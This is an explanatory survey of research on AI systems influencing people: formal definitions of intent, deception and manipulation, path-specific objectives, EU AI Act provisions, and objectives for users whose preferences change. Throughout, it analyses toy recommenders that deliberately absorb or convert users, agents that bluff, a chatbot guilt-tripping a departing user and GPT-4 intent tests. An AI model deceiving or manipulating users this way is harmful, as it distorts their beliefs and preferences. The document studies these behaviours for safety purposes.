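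The designer must also observe the delicate state at least partly, which is hard for beliefs and preferences. Carey, Langlois and colleagues proposed an earlier design in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), which predicts what a user would click on if her opinions had not changed. They suggested training the prediction model on people who had each seen only one post, so that earlier posts could not have influenced them. One reply to Armstrong and Gorman objects that this would leave very little data and might make the recommendations much worse.

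### When influence is the purpose

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) later applied path-specific objectives to deception in two small games. In the first, a player is strong nine times out of ten, and an opponent wants to attack only if the player is weak. The player earns 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for taking its preferred action, which is to defend if strong and retreat if weak. Because weakness is rare, the opponent's best policy is to attack only if the player retreats. A weak player therefore earns 2 by defending, which conceals its weakness, and only 1 by retreating. When the researchers removed the path from the player's action to the opponent's decision during training, the player gained nothing by bluffing and learned to retreat when weak.

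In the second game, a player sees a number and sends a report to a partner, who bets on what the number is. The player is rewarded when the partner bets correctly, but one time in ten it can get a larger reward by misleading the partner. Its reward depends entirely on the partner's bet, so when the path through the bet was removed, the player gained nothing from any report, true or false, and learned nothing.

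Sahbane and colleagues compared this with *shielding*, in which training accepts a new policy only if it passes a check for deception in every possible situation. Shielding produced the best honest policy in both games. But it requires a safe policy to start from, and checking every situation may be impractical in settings larger than these games.

The tutoring program from the earlier example would have the same problem as the player in the second game. If the designer marks the student's understanding as delicate, the easy exercise scores 1.2 and the useful one 1.1, so the tutor stops teaching. If the designer doesn't mark it as delicate, the tutor keeps teaching, but it may also gain from giving her a false belief that raises her score.

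### Removing a motive or limiting a result

The penalty from Carroll and colleagues limits how far a user's preferences move, regardless of why the system moves them. A path-specific objective removes the reward for moving them but doesn't limit how far they move. With the gripping video V among the options, the path-specific recommender shows V. A penalty of 0.5 for leaving the user absorbed would lower V's score from 1.6 to 1.1 and N's from 1.4 to 0.9, so the recommender would choose G, which scores 1.2.

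A penalty for departing from the user's initial interests gives the recommender a reason to prevent changes the user would have made on her own, whereas a path-specific objective gives it no reason to help or hinder those changes. Krueger and colleagues think this kind of indifference is often better than an incentive to preserve people's preferences, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence.

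## When does a system intend to influence someone?

Suppose two recommenders both show the gripping video V and leave the same user absorbed in a single topic. In training, the first earned a point for every click, including the later clicks she made because she was absorbed. The second earned points as though her interests had stayed broad, so it gained nothing by narrowing them. The effect on her is identical, but only the first seems to have narrowed her interests on purpose. Formal definitions of intent try to make this difference calculable. Under these definitions, a system intends an outcome if it chose its policy because the policy would bring about that outcome.

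### Fixing the outcome in advance

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intent in terms of an agent's beliefs and wants. The beliefs are a set of causal models, each with a probability, and the wants are a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number. An agent intends an *action* if it has at least one alternative and expects the action to be at least as good as any other. Someone having an epileptic seizure has no alternative, so they do not intend it.

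Intending an *outcome* is harder to define. Roughly, an agent intends to affect an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. The test holds the outcome fixed at what it would be under the chosen action, whatever the agent does. If some alternative action then becomes at least as good as the chosen one, the agent intended to affect the outcome.

In one of the paper's examples, Louis's cousin Rufus stands between him and an inheritance, so Louis plants a bomb at the table where Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb and risk prison, so he intends to affect whether Rufus dies. If Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant it, so her death is a side effect.

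Now suppose Louis wants them both dead, and either death would be reason enough to act. If one death were guaranteed whatever he did, he would still have the other as a motive, so this simple test implies that he intended neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for a set of outcomes that would remove the reason to act if all of them were guaranteed, but not if any were left out. They count every outcome in the set as intended.

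Whether an outcome counts as intended depends on which alternatives the agent's choice is compared with. In another example, a man can choose between two jobs that each pay $1,000. The first would impress his girlfriend and the second would please his parents, and he takes the first. Compared with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with the second job, he intends only to impress her, since he would have earned the money either way. So this definition also needs a baseline, although here the baseline is another action the agent could have taken.

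Whether a system intends an outcome also depends on how finely the modeller divides events into variables. In a version of the trolley problem, someone pulls a lever to send a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop before it reaches five others. This person intends the hit but not the death if the model has a separate variable for each, but intends the death if a single variable covers both. Similarly, suppose an absorbed user clicks more and also loses touch with her friends. Whether the recommender intends her isolation depends on whether the model has separate variables for isolation and absorption.

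### Intent in criminal law

Courts are less forgiving about side effects. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, bases his definitions on criminal law, mostly English and American, partly so that what developers mean by intent has some chance of matching what a court would decide. On his account, a system *directly* intends a result of its action if it meets four conditions:

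- It could have acted differently.
- It can observe or infer the result.
- It foresees that the action can cause the result.
- It aims at the result, or it had an alternative that it expected to be less likely to cause it.

The toy recommender could have shown G instead of N. If it can infer from clicks that a user is absorbed, and can predict that N will absorb her, it meets all four conditions, none of which requires working out what the recommender gains.

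The second half of the last condition lets us infer an aim from a choice, as a jury would if someone fired a loaded gun at another person's head. Read literally, it covers far too much. A self-driving car that predicts some risk of a crash on every trip could have stayed in the garage, so under this condition it would intend any crash it caused. Ashton recognises this problem and says one would have to balance the condition against the system's task.

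An intended result doesn't have to be likely. An assassin who takes a long shot and hits still intended to kill. The attempt also doesn't have to succeed, or even be capable of succeeding. Someone who plants a fake bomb, believing it is real, intends the explosion. By the same reasoning, a recommender that shows N to a user who turns out to be immune still intended to absorb her.

Ashton also defines *oblique* intent, which covers side effects that the agent foresees as almost certain. His main example is a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He gains nothing from the passengers' deaths, but English law can still treat them as murder. If the bomb has only a one-in-ten chance of exploding, the deaths are not almost certain when he plants it, but they are almost certain if his plan works. Ashton counts that as enough for oblique intent. *Extending counterfactual accounts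 of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds this category to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, under which the bomber does not intend the deaths.

Oblique intent could cover the second recommender from the start of this section. The recommender gains nothing from absorbing the user, but V always absorbs her, so the absorption would count as obliquely intended if the recommender could foresee it. However, a system has little reason to learn to predict its effects on people if its training ignores those effects, and both direct and oblique intent require foresight. Ashton notes a similar difficulty with model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system can learn to choose very good actions without explicitly predicting their effects.

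### The reason for showing N

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward and colleagues keep the idea of fixing an outcome in advance but apply it to whole policies. Let π be the system's policy, π′ an alternative, and *Y*(π) the outcomes that π would produce. The system intends those outcomes if

E[*U*(π′, *Y*(π))] ≥ E[*U*(π)],

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. In words, the alternative would be at least as good if it came with the same outcomes.

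The toy recommender gets 1.4 expected clicks from showing N. If the user were going to become absorbed anyway, it would get 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 from showing G, so absorbing her was the reason for showing N. The first click was not a reason, because if it were equally likely with either item, the recommender would still get only 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 from G.

The definition also distinguishes the two recommenders that show V. For the one rewarded for every click, V is worth 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6. Guaranteeing the absorption raises G to 1.5, and guaranteeing V's better chance of a first click raises it to 1.3, so neither is enough alone. Guaranteeing both raises G to 1.6, so the recommender intended both. For the other recommender, whose score treats the user's interests as broad whatever it does, V is worth 1.3. Guaranteeing the better chance of a first click raises G to 1.3, so the click was its only reason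 for showing V.

A system can have a control incentive without the matching intent. When the second click has a weight of just 0.2, the toy recommender has a control incentive over the user's interests, but it shows G to get the first click and does not intend to change her. Ward and colleagues prove that a system can intend an outcome only if the graph has a path from its decision through that outcome to its utility, which is also the graphical test for a control incentive.

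They also prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. An actual cause makes a difference to the outcome when we hold certain other facts fixed. Suppose Suzy breaks a bottle by throwing a rock, and Billy would have broken it with his own rock if she hadn't thrown hers. Her throw is still an actual cause, because if we hold fixed the fact that Billy didn't throw, the bottle would have survived without her throw.

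The theorem means an agent can't intend something it believes it can't influence, which fixes a flaw in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. They say the particular outcome an agent intends is the best one it considers possible. This works for a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation, because it implies that the surgeon intended the patient to survive. But Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that is rewarded when its user watches and does best when she falls asleep with the app running. Although the recommender can't make her fall asleep, the older definition implies that it intends her to watch only when she is asleep.

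To avoid this, Ward and colleagues define intent separately for each *setting*, meaning each way the random inputs could turn out. This has an odd result in the toy example, where a ten-sided die decides the second click and absorption makes a difference only on a roll of 7, 8 or 9. Under this definition, the recommender did not intentionally absorb her on a roll of 3, even though it showed her the same item for the same reason and could not know the roll. It would make more sense for an audit to ask whether the system intends the change in at least one setting.

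### Testing for intent from outside

These calculations require knowing the system's goals and beliefs, which are hard to find in a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural definition: a system intends an outcome if it changes its policy when that outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two definitions agree if the system finds the best policy whichever outcome is guaranteed, and prefers its usual policy to an alternative only when the usual one earns strictly more. Real systems meet these conditions approximately at best.

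For example, they reinterpret other researchers' experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers placed it directly in front of the trained agent, the agent ignored it and kept running to the end. The agent behaved the same way even when the coin was guaranteed, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for running. Agents trained with coins in varied places stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of them, which suggests they had intended to get it.

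Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. When a user thought he was having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was already coming, it advised him about the aspirin. The change is evidence that the model had intended its first answer to get him medical help.

In another test, they instructed the model to make a user say "banana". The model gave hints about a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned a banana, and continued when the user mentioned an apple. When they told the model that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the user first towards "monkey" and then towards "banana". So the definition also covers intermediate steps.

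The last test gave a misleading result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. According to the test, this means it had translated the instructions in order to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence was only supposed to guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4, but it also changed how the model interpreted or weighed the request. This is difficult to avoid with language models, because the observer has to guarantee an outcome by writing about it. The published examples are individual exchanges, so they illustrate the test but don't measure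 how reliable it is.

For recommenders, the result of the behavioural test can depend on whether the system includes the training process or only the rule it produced. Suppose training has turned the toy recommender into a fixed rule, "show N first". It still shows N to a user who will become absorbed anyway, so the test detects no intent. If its developers retrained it on such users, it would learn to show G, and the test would detect intent. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploiting user tampering also compares recommenders trained in different worlds. Including training in the comparison seems better here, because training selected N for its effect on the user.

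### Deception, manipulation and intent

Carroll and colleagues find broad agreement that deception involves an intention to create a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. A formal definition therefore needs a test for intent and a test for belief, and Ward and three co-authors built their 2023 definition of AI deception from these two elements. However, in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) cite their earlier review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39% of which gave no formal definition of deception.

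The bluffing game from Sahbane and colleagues shows how the two tests work together. A weak player who defends earns 2, because the opponent believes the player is strong and doesn't attack. If the opponent would believe this anyway, the player could retreat, which it prefers, and earn 3. So the player defended to create that belief. It can also observe that it is weak, so by this definition it deceived its opponent.

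Franklin and colleagues quote a definition from Carroll and colleagues, under which a system is manipulative if it "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a human", intentionally and covertly. Ward and colleagues object that the meaning of "as if" is unclear here, and offer their behavioural definition to make such claims testable. On this reading, the toy recommender manipulates its user if it shows N in order to absorb her and she is unaware of how it is trying to change her.

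The tutoring program with the same numbers also passes the test for intent. If the student were going to learn the method anyway, the easy exercise would yield 1.5 correct answers and the hard one 1.4, so the program chose the hard one to teach her. Passing the test shows that the change was the system's purpose but doesn't establish whether that purpose was good. In the quoted definition, only covertness can distinguish the tutoring program from the recommender, and it would do so if the student knows that the program is trying to teach her and the user doesn't know what the recommender is doing.

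*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton et al., 2021) defines manipulation without requiring intent. A language model's communication is manipulative if a person registers it, responds in a way that benefits the model, and is influenced by at least one of three means. The communication may bypass her rational deliberation, put her in a faulty mental state, or threaten her with a penalty if she doesn't comply. These are close to Noggle's three categories of bypassing reason, trickery and pressure. One can often judge whether the model benefited by consulting the objective its developers trained it on.

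Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is broad and might include a story that plays on the reader's emotions. They also doubt that the training objective is enough to identify a benefit. A language model trained to predict internet text scores well by predicting accurately, whether or not a reader later gives in to a guilt trip it has copied.

### Accidents, imitation and recklessness

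Requiring intent excludes accidents, but it may also excuse cases that most people would want to include.

Suppose a chatbot has learned from novels and online arguments how people make each other feel guilty. A user says she is leaving, and it replies with a guilt trip because guilt trips tend to come next in such conversations. If it would write the same reply to someone who was certain to stay, then keeping her there was not its reason for writing it. By Ward's definition, it did not intend to keep her there, even though she receives the same message as she would from a chatbot that did.

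One reply is that a good imitator may copy the purpose as well as the words. Carroll and colleagues cite some disputed evidence that language models infer the hidden states of the people who wrote their training text. A model imitating a manipulative person in this way might drop the guilt trip once the user agreed to stay, and then the behavioural test would detect intent. If the model doesn't adapt, one can still call the message harmful and hold the developer responsible.

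Recklessness is a bigger gap. Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have adapted, someone is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that people can manipulate others without being aware of any intention to do so, as long as they intend to achieve some aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. This could describe many recommenders, which pursue clicks by whatever means training rewards.

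A definition of recklessness would cover cases that even oblique intent leaves out. Suppose a video absorbs one viewer in five, and a recommender shows it only to get the first click. The recommender would be reckless if it predicts the 20% risk and shows the video anyway. It would not have oblique intent, because absorption is neither its aim nor almost certain to follow.

Ashton thinks recklessness is in many ways harder for programmers to prevent than intended harm. To prevent it, they need a ranking of how bad different outcomes are and a standard from outside the system for how much risk is acceptable. They also have to account for the number of users. If each user has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmed, a system with 10,000 users will harm ten of them on average and will almost certainly harm at least one.

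Recklessness still requires awareness of the risk. A system that can't predict its effects on people could at most be negligent, meaning that it should have been aware of the risk by some standard. Ashton leaves open whether that standard should be a reasonable person or a reasonable algorithm. It may be easier to apply these concepts to the company that runs a recommender, since the company can study the recommender's effects even if the recommender can't predict them.

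Intent may also be impossible to verify without access to the system's goals and its model of the world. Ashton replies that algorithms are in principle easier to examine than people. He quotes an English trial judge who told a jury that one can't take the top off a man's head and look at his intent, and points out that one can look inside an algorithm. But Carroll and colleagues note that these models of the world are often implicit in language models and in model-free reinforcement learning. Behavioural tests avoid the need to look inside, but the tester must be able to change the system's environment in the right ways, which outside auditors can rarely do on a commercial platform.

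### Objective or effect in European law

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems. The 2023 draft that Franklin and colleagues examined covers systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective to or the effect of materially ..." someone's behaviour. The system must do so by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be likely to.

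A distorting effect on behaviour can therefore be enough, even if nobody intended it. Intent still matters because the word "purposefully" describes the technique. Franklin and colleagues interpret the word using the account of intent in Carroll's survey, so they attribute the purpose to the system. The word could also refer to the developer's purpose, in which case a manipulative strategy that a recommender discovered by itself might fall outside the ban unless it was subliminal.

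Courts have had to decide whose state of mind matters when software acts. In a 2020 case that Ashton describes, a trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the going rate after another company's software failed. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the programmer knew when he wrote the code, because the program was deterministic. It's less clear that this approach would work for a system that learns its own strategy. Countries also differ on whether market manipulation has to be intentional. According to Carroll and colleagues, it does in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

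The other conditions in the European text exclude some systems that the intent condition would not. The toy recommender intends to absorb its user, and on three rolls of the die in ten, absorption makes her click when she otherwise would not have. But an extra click is hardly significant harm, so the recommender would probably be legal. The tutor probably would be too, since it improves the student's ability to decide. However, impaired judgement is difficult to define without referring to manipulation. Franklin and colleagues propose that an informed decision requires comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI's influence and the absence of manipulation. The last requirement makes the definition circular, because the ban uses impaired decisions to identify manipulation.

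According to Starace and colleagues, the final EU AI Act prohibits putting systems on the market if they use deceptive techniques to materially distort behaviour and cause significant harm. The Act exempts research and development before a system reaches the market. The European Commission's guidelines confirm that the Act does not cover systems developed solely to study deceptive stimuli.

Franklin and colleagues object mainly that the 2023 text protects people's behaviour but not their preferences. If a system changes what someone wants today, the harmful decision may come much later, when it will be hard to trace back to the system. By then, the person may also be acting on preferences they regard as their own. Franklin and colleagues recommend that the law explicitly prohibit AI systems from purposefully distorting preferences.

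## Which of a person's changing preferences should judge the system?

To enforce a ban on distorting preferences, like the one Franklin and colleagues recommend, someone has to decide which preferences are distorted. Asking the person who holds them may not settle this, because the system may have changed her standards too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, the 2024 paper by Carroll, Foote, Siththaranjan, Russell and Dragan, begins with an example. Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant's developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, it might learn that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice could then end up content and approve of what the assistant did, even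 though she would have been horrified by it at the start.

### A model in which the standards can change

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement-learning task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function that scores each step. The *dynamic-reward model*, or DR-MDP, adds a set of *cognitive states*. A cognitive state, written θ, is everything in the person that affects how she evaluates things, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change which cognitive state the person is in.

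Let *R*(θ, *t*) be the score the person in state θ would give to what happens at step *t*. She can score that step even if she is in a different state when it happens, just as a sober person can have views about what her friends should let her do when she is drunk.

The paper's main example is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. He recovers if the system then leaves him alone for a step.

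| | System leaves Bob alone | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's score | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob's score | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see this content, even when he has become a conspiracy theorist, while Converted Bob always does. The paper calls such a case *normatively ambiguous*, because no policy is best by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach.

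Treating Bob's cognitive state as part of the state of the world, with a single reward function that depends on it, doesn't settle the question, because someone still has to decide which version of Bob should supply the function's score at each step. The paper proves that an ordinary decision process can represent any way of scoring whole histories, provided its states record enough of the past, but the designer has to choose the way of scoring first.

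A person's *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over the sequences of cognitive states she would go through under an inaction policy, and the paper counts any departure from it as influence. Bob would stay as he is if left alone, so showing him conspiracy content even once counts as influence. Whether a system should influence him depends on its objective, and the paper compares eight objectives.

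### Judging by the person now, afterwards or before

*Real-time reward* adds up *R*(θₜ, *t*) over all steps *t*, where θₜ is the person's cognitive state at step *t*. The intuition is that each moment should be judged only by the preferences the person has at that moment. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks have roughly this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

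With any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy converts Bob. Over five steps, for example, leaving him alone scores 50, while showing him conspiracy content every time scores 300.

One could argue that if the numbers are right, Bob is better off converted. This argument assumes that we can add up a person's satisfaction over time, and that a point represents the same amount of satisfaction for natural Bob and converted Bob. Perhaps natural Bob should object more strongly when the horizon is longer, so that converting him never produces the higher total. But converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and according to the paper, this back-and-forth would never end.

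Real-time reward can favour influencing a person even when their original and altered selves both prefer inaction. In another of the paper's examples, the original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the altered self scores them at 25 and 20. Over three steps, inaction earns only 15, but influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the altered self gives both options higher scores.

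*Final reward* is the sum of *R*(θₕ, *t*), where θₕ is the person's cognitive state at the end. The intuition is that people judge better in hindsight, but the system can change the person who does the judging. A single exposure turns Bob into someone who scores that exposure at 100, so the objective rewards converting him even if the horizon is one step. Training on people's ratings of finished responses can resemble this objective.

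*Initial reward* is the sum of *R*(θ₀, *t*), where θ₀ is the person's cognitive state at the start. Later changes in the person's standards can't affect this score, so the system seems to have no reason to cause them. This protects Bob if he starts out natural. If he is already converted at the start, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy content, and if he happened to recover, the system would convert him again. The paper calls this *lock-in*. Asking Bob for his preferences again later may not help, because if the system has kept him converted, he will probably ask to stay that way.

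Initial reward can also give a system an incentive to change someone. Parfit's reluctant poet, whom the paper calls Derek, starts out wanting to be a poet, so the system earns the most initial reward by making him one, even though he then rates each step at −10. In similar examples, the person can end up arbitrarily unhappy without any change in the best policy.

Under final reward, the best policy is to encourage Derek at every step except the last. He apparently then regains his old ambition by the end and, as a poet, approves of all those steps.

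### Judging by the person she would have become

People also change without a system's help, and a judge fixed at the start can hold them back. *Natural-shifts reward* therefore uses the standards the person would have developed under the inaction policy. If *p*(θ, *t*) is the probability that she would have been in state θ at step *t*, the score for that step is

the sum, over all θ, of *p*(θ, *t*) × *R*(θ, *t*).

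The preferences used to judge the system can mature over time, but the system can't choose which preferences are used. According to the paper, the same idea appears in the natural-preference term of Carroll's 2022 recommender objective and in the policy baseline that Farquhar and colleagues use for delicate states. The idea's weaknesses therefore matter for both.

Bob would stay natural if left alone, so natural-shifts reward protects him. But a system that maximizes this reward also passes up any improvement on the natural course. Suppose a pupil finds mathematics dull and always would if left alone. She scores a lesson at −1 now, but after one lesson she would score every later one at 3. Ten lessons would give her a real-time total of −1 + 9 × 3 = 26. Under the preferences she would have if left alone, the same ten lessons total −10, so the system never offers her one.

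Natural-shifts reward can also push someone away from the natural course. In Derek's case, satisfying the ambition he would naturally have kept makes him lose it.

The same thing happens with the clickbait in the earlier example. If the feed had shown only ordinary news, the reader would have kept trusting it. That trusting reader would score clickbait higher than ordinary news every time, so a system judged by her preferences keeps showing it. The real reader loses her trust in the feed, but this never lowers the system's score.

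Averaging over possible natural selves creates another problem. Suppose Bob has a 40% chance of becoming a conspiracy theorist without the system's help. From then on, leaving him alone scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34, while showing him conspiracy content scores 0.6 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = −20. The system therefore shows him the content, which raises his chance of conversion from 40% to 100%. With these scores, the system does this whenever his natural chance of conversion exceeds about 35%.

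So far, the natural course has started from when the system was first used. Many systems plan again at every step, and for them it may start from the person as she is now. Suppose Bob is already converted. He scores conspiracy content at 100 today, but would naturally recover by tomorrow. The best plan is to show it to him once more and then stop. Tomorrow he is still converted, because the system showed it to him today, so the best plan is the same again. The 2024 paper's results for systems that replan in this way confirm that they never let Bob recover. Krakovna's stepwise baseline has the same weakness, because it also treats past damage as normal.

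Judging the system by several sets of preferences at once helps in some cases. The 2022 objective gave equal weight to a user's present, initial and natural preferences. For converted Bob, each piece of conspiracy content would then score 100 − 100 − 100 = −100, while leaving natural Bob alone scores 30 per step, so converting him would lower the system's score. The same objective doesn't protect Derek. Suppose that, given his ambition, each step as a poet is worth 10 and any other life is worth 0. Being a poet then scores −10 + 10 + 10 = 10 per step, so the system still pushes him into it.

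### Forbidding influence or ignoring the future

*Constrained real-time reward* maximises real-time reward, but only among policies that leave the natural reward evolution unchanged. The designer can then let the system please the person as she is at each moment, since it can't affect how her preferences change. Bob and Derek are both safe. But the rule forbids teaching as well as manipulation, and in most of the paper's examples it permits only inaction. Read strictly, it could even forbid telling someone the weather forecast, if that would change how she evaluates her plans.

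Under *myopic reward*, the system always chooses the action that the person currently scores highest. Ignoring future rewards is meant to keep the system from changing people to obtain them. Like other short horizons, this removes only some incentives. The system leaves natural Bob alone, but it keeps converted Bob converted, pushes Derek into poetry and shows the trusting reader clickbait.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. In 2016, YouTube ranked videos using predictions of how long a user would watch over a whole session. Picking the video with the best prediction looks like a one-step decision. But the paper points out that if a company keeps retraining the predictions on the results of its latest recommendations, it alternates between the two steps of a standard reinforcement-learning method, evaluating a policy and improving it. With accurate enough predictions,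 this process would arrive at the same policy as training with a long horizon. Real recommenders may not reach that policy, because users and content keep changing and companies filter the results.

### A single authority or a veto for everyone

*Privileged reward* scores every step by one cognitive state, θ\*, that the designer considers authoritative. It might be the state a person would be in without cognitive biases, or that of an *ideal observer* who is calm, impartial and fully informed. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition appeals to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Nobody can put a person into such a state to ask what she would prefer.

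Less ambitious versions have a similar problem. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudging, judge nudges by people's "purified" preferences. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that behavioural economics has not found that people have a stable ranking of alternatives, so there may be nothing consistent to purify. Even if the designer chooses an admirable standard, acting on it can destroy it. For example, a designer who privileges Derek's ambition will make him a poet.

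The paper's own proposal, *ParetoUD*, avoids choosing between the selves. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if, for every cognitive state θ that the person could reach,

E[sum of *R*(θ, *t*) under the policy] ≥ E[sum of *R*(θ, *t*) under inaction].

Under ParetoUD, every possible self must consider the policy at least as good as inaction. This requirement comes from the participation constraint in game theory, under which nobody would rather leave the deal. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another. Each self compares only its own scores, so the scores don't have to be comparable between selves.

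In an example where this works, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. After taking up either career, Taylor would prefer it to the other. But both possible future Taylors agree with the undecided Taylor that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career.

Such agreement is rare in the paper's examples. Natural Bob rates being shown one piece of conspiracy content 110 points below being left alone, so he vetoes it. ParetoUD then permits only inaction, which always passes because it is never worse than itself. The paper acknowledges that this is often too conservative, and adds that if nothing else passes, the designers may need to ask whether they should build the system at all.

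The test also gives a veto to selves who would exist only if the system created them. Suppose a third option is to show Bob material that teaches him to spot false claims. Natural Bob scores it at 20, but converted Bob hates it and scores it at −200. Converted Bob's score makes the option fail the test, even if the system never converts Bob.

ParetoUD can favour a policy that every self prefers even though it makes the person feel less satisfied at the time. The paper describes Charlie, who drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and scores his situation at −1. The system can frighten him about dehydration so that he aims for three units and drinks two. His original self would score two units at 0. His frightened self scores them at −5, because he is anxious and still missing his target, but he would find one unit even worse. Every self therefore prefers two units to one, and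 ParetoUD favours frightening him. Carroll and colleagues consider this result hard to assess and admit the example is implausible.

### Philosophers on choices that change the chooser

Parfit argued in 1982 that nobody can judge a life from outside time, because every judgement is made at a particular moment. Under what he called the present-aim theory, it is rational to act on one's current aims. This roughly amounts to judging by initial reward, updated whenever the person makes a new decision.

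Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, considers someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries and will prefer being married if she doesn't. He concludes that what she ought to do doesn't depend on how she would feel about either life if she didn't lead it. If he is right, natural-shifts reward often uses the wrong preferences, as when it evaluates Derek's life as a poet by the preferences he would have had if he had never become one.

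ParetoUD would also struggle with the marriage, because one of her selves would veto any change from what would happen without the system. If she would stay unmarried by default, her married self vetoes the wedding, and she stays unmarried and wishes she were married. If she would drift into marriage, her unmarried self vetoes any attempt to stop it, and she ends up married and wishes she weren't.

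McKerlie (2007) agrees with a broad version of Bykvist's solution, which says that when a choice will create one of two conflicting selves, it is prudent to choose the one who will have higher well-being. But if well-being means satisfaction, this favours turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. One could reply that a conspiracy theorist has low well-being however satisfied he is, but that requires a standard of well-being beyond his own scores.

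Such a standard is hard to find if a person's preferences are supposed to provide it. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist argues that we risk incoherence if preferences determine what is better for us and desires determine what is good for us. *Well-Being, The Self, and Radical Change* (2019) discusses the common view that the best choice leads to the future with the greatest welfare, judged by facts about the person and the world at that future time. The chapter notes that many radical changes seem bad for the person who undergoes them, and that this view has trouble explaining why.

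The debate about nudging has run into the same problem. Thaler and Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) discusses a concern that L. A. Paul and Sunstein raised about this test in 2019. Some nudges lead to *transformative experiences*, which change a person's values, and she may approve of the nudge afterwards only because of that change. When the test relies on this later approval, it has the same flaw as final reward, since converted Bob approves of his conversion.

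In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) describe a different difficulty. For some life-changing choices, people might be happy with whichever option they ended up with, so asking them afterwards can't identify the better one. Paul and Sunstein think comparing welfare might settle such cases, although it may be impossible to measure the two possible lives on a common scale.

According to the 2024 paper, Pettigrew proposes instead that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it. Unambiguous desirability extends this condition to whole policies and to every self the person could become. Pettigrew's version is more permissive, because each approval can give some weight to the values the person has at other times. For example, a smoker who wants to respect her future self might approve of a nudge that goes against her current cravings.

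This weighting comes from Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), which he wrote after a long struggle over whether to adopt a child. He might prefer to stay child-free given his present values, but prefer to adopt given the values he would have as a parent. He argues that he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values and decide by taking a weighted average of what they want.

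Natural-shifts reward is also a weighted average. Its weights are the probabilities that each self would have existed anyway, and different weights give different answers.

Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's theory makes significant progress but see problems with applying it over many steps. Someone who reassesses the weights at every decision may keep abandoning her earlier plans. It also matters who chooses the weights. Pettigrew could decide how much his own possible future as a parent should count, but a recommender with the same freedom over its users could give most of the weight to whichever of a user's selves clicks most.

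### What the toy cases prove

The table shows the best policy for each objective in three of the paper's examples. Bob starts out natural, and the reader starts out trusting her feed.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | News reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Ordinary news, with clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Converts him | Makes him a poet until the last step | Ordinary news |
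| Initial | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Ordinary news |
| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
| Privileged | Depends on the chosen self | Depends on the chosen self | Depends on the chosen self |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Ordinary news |

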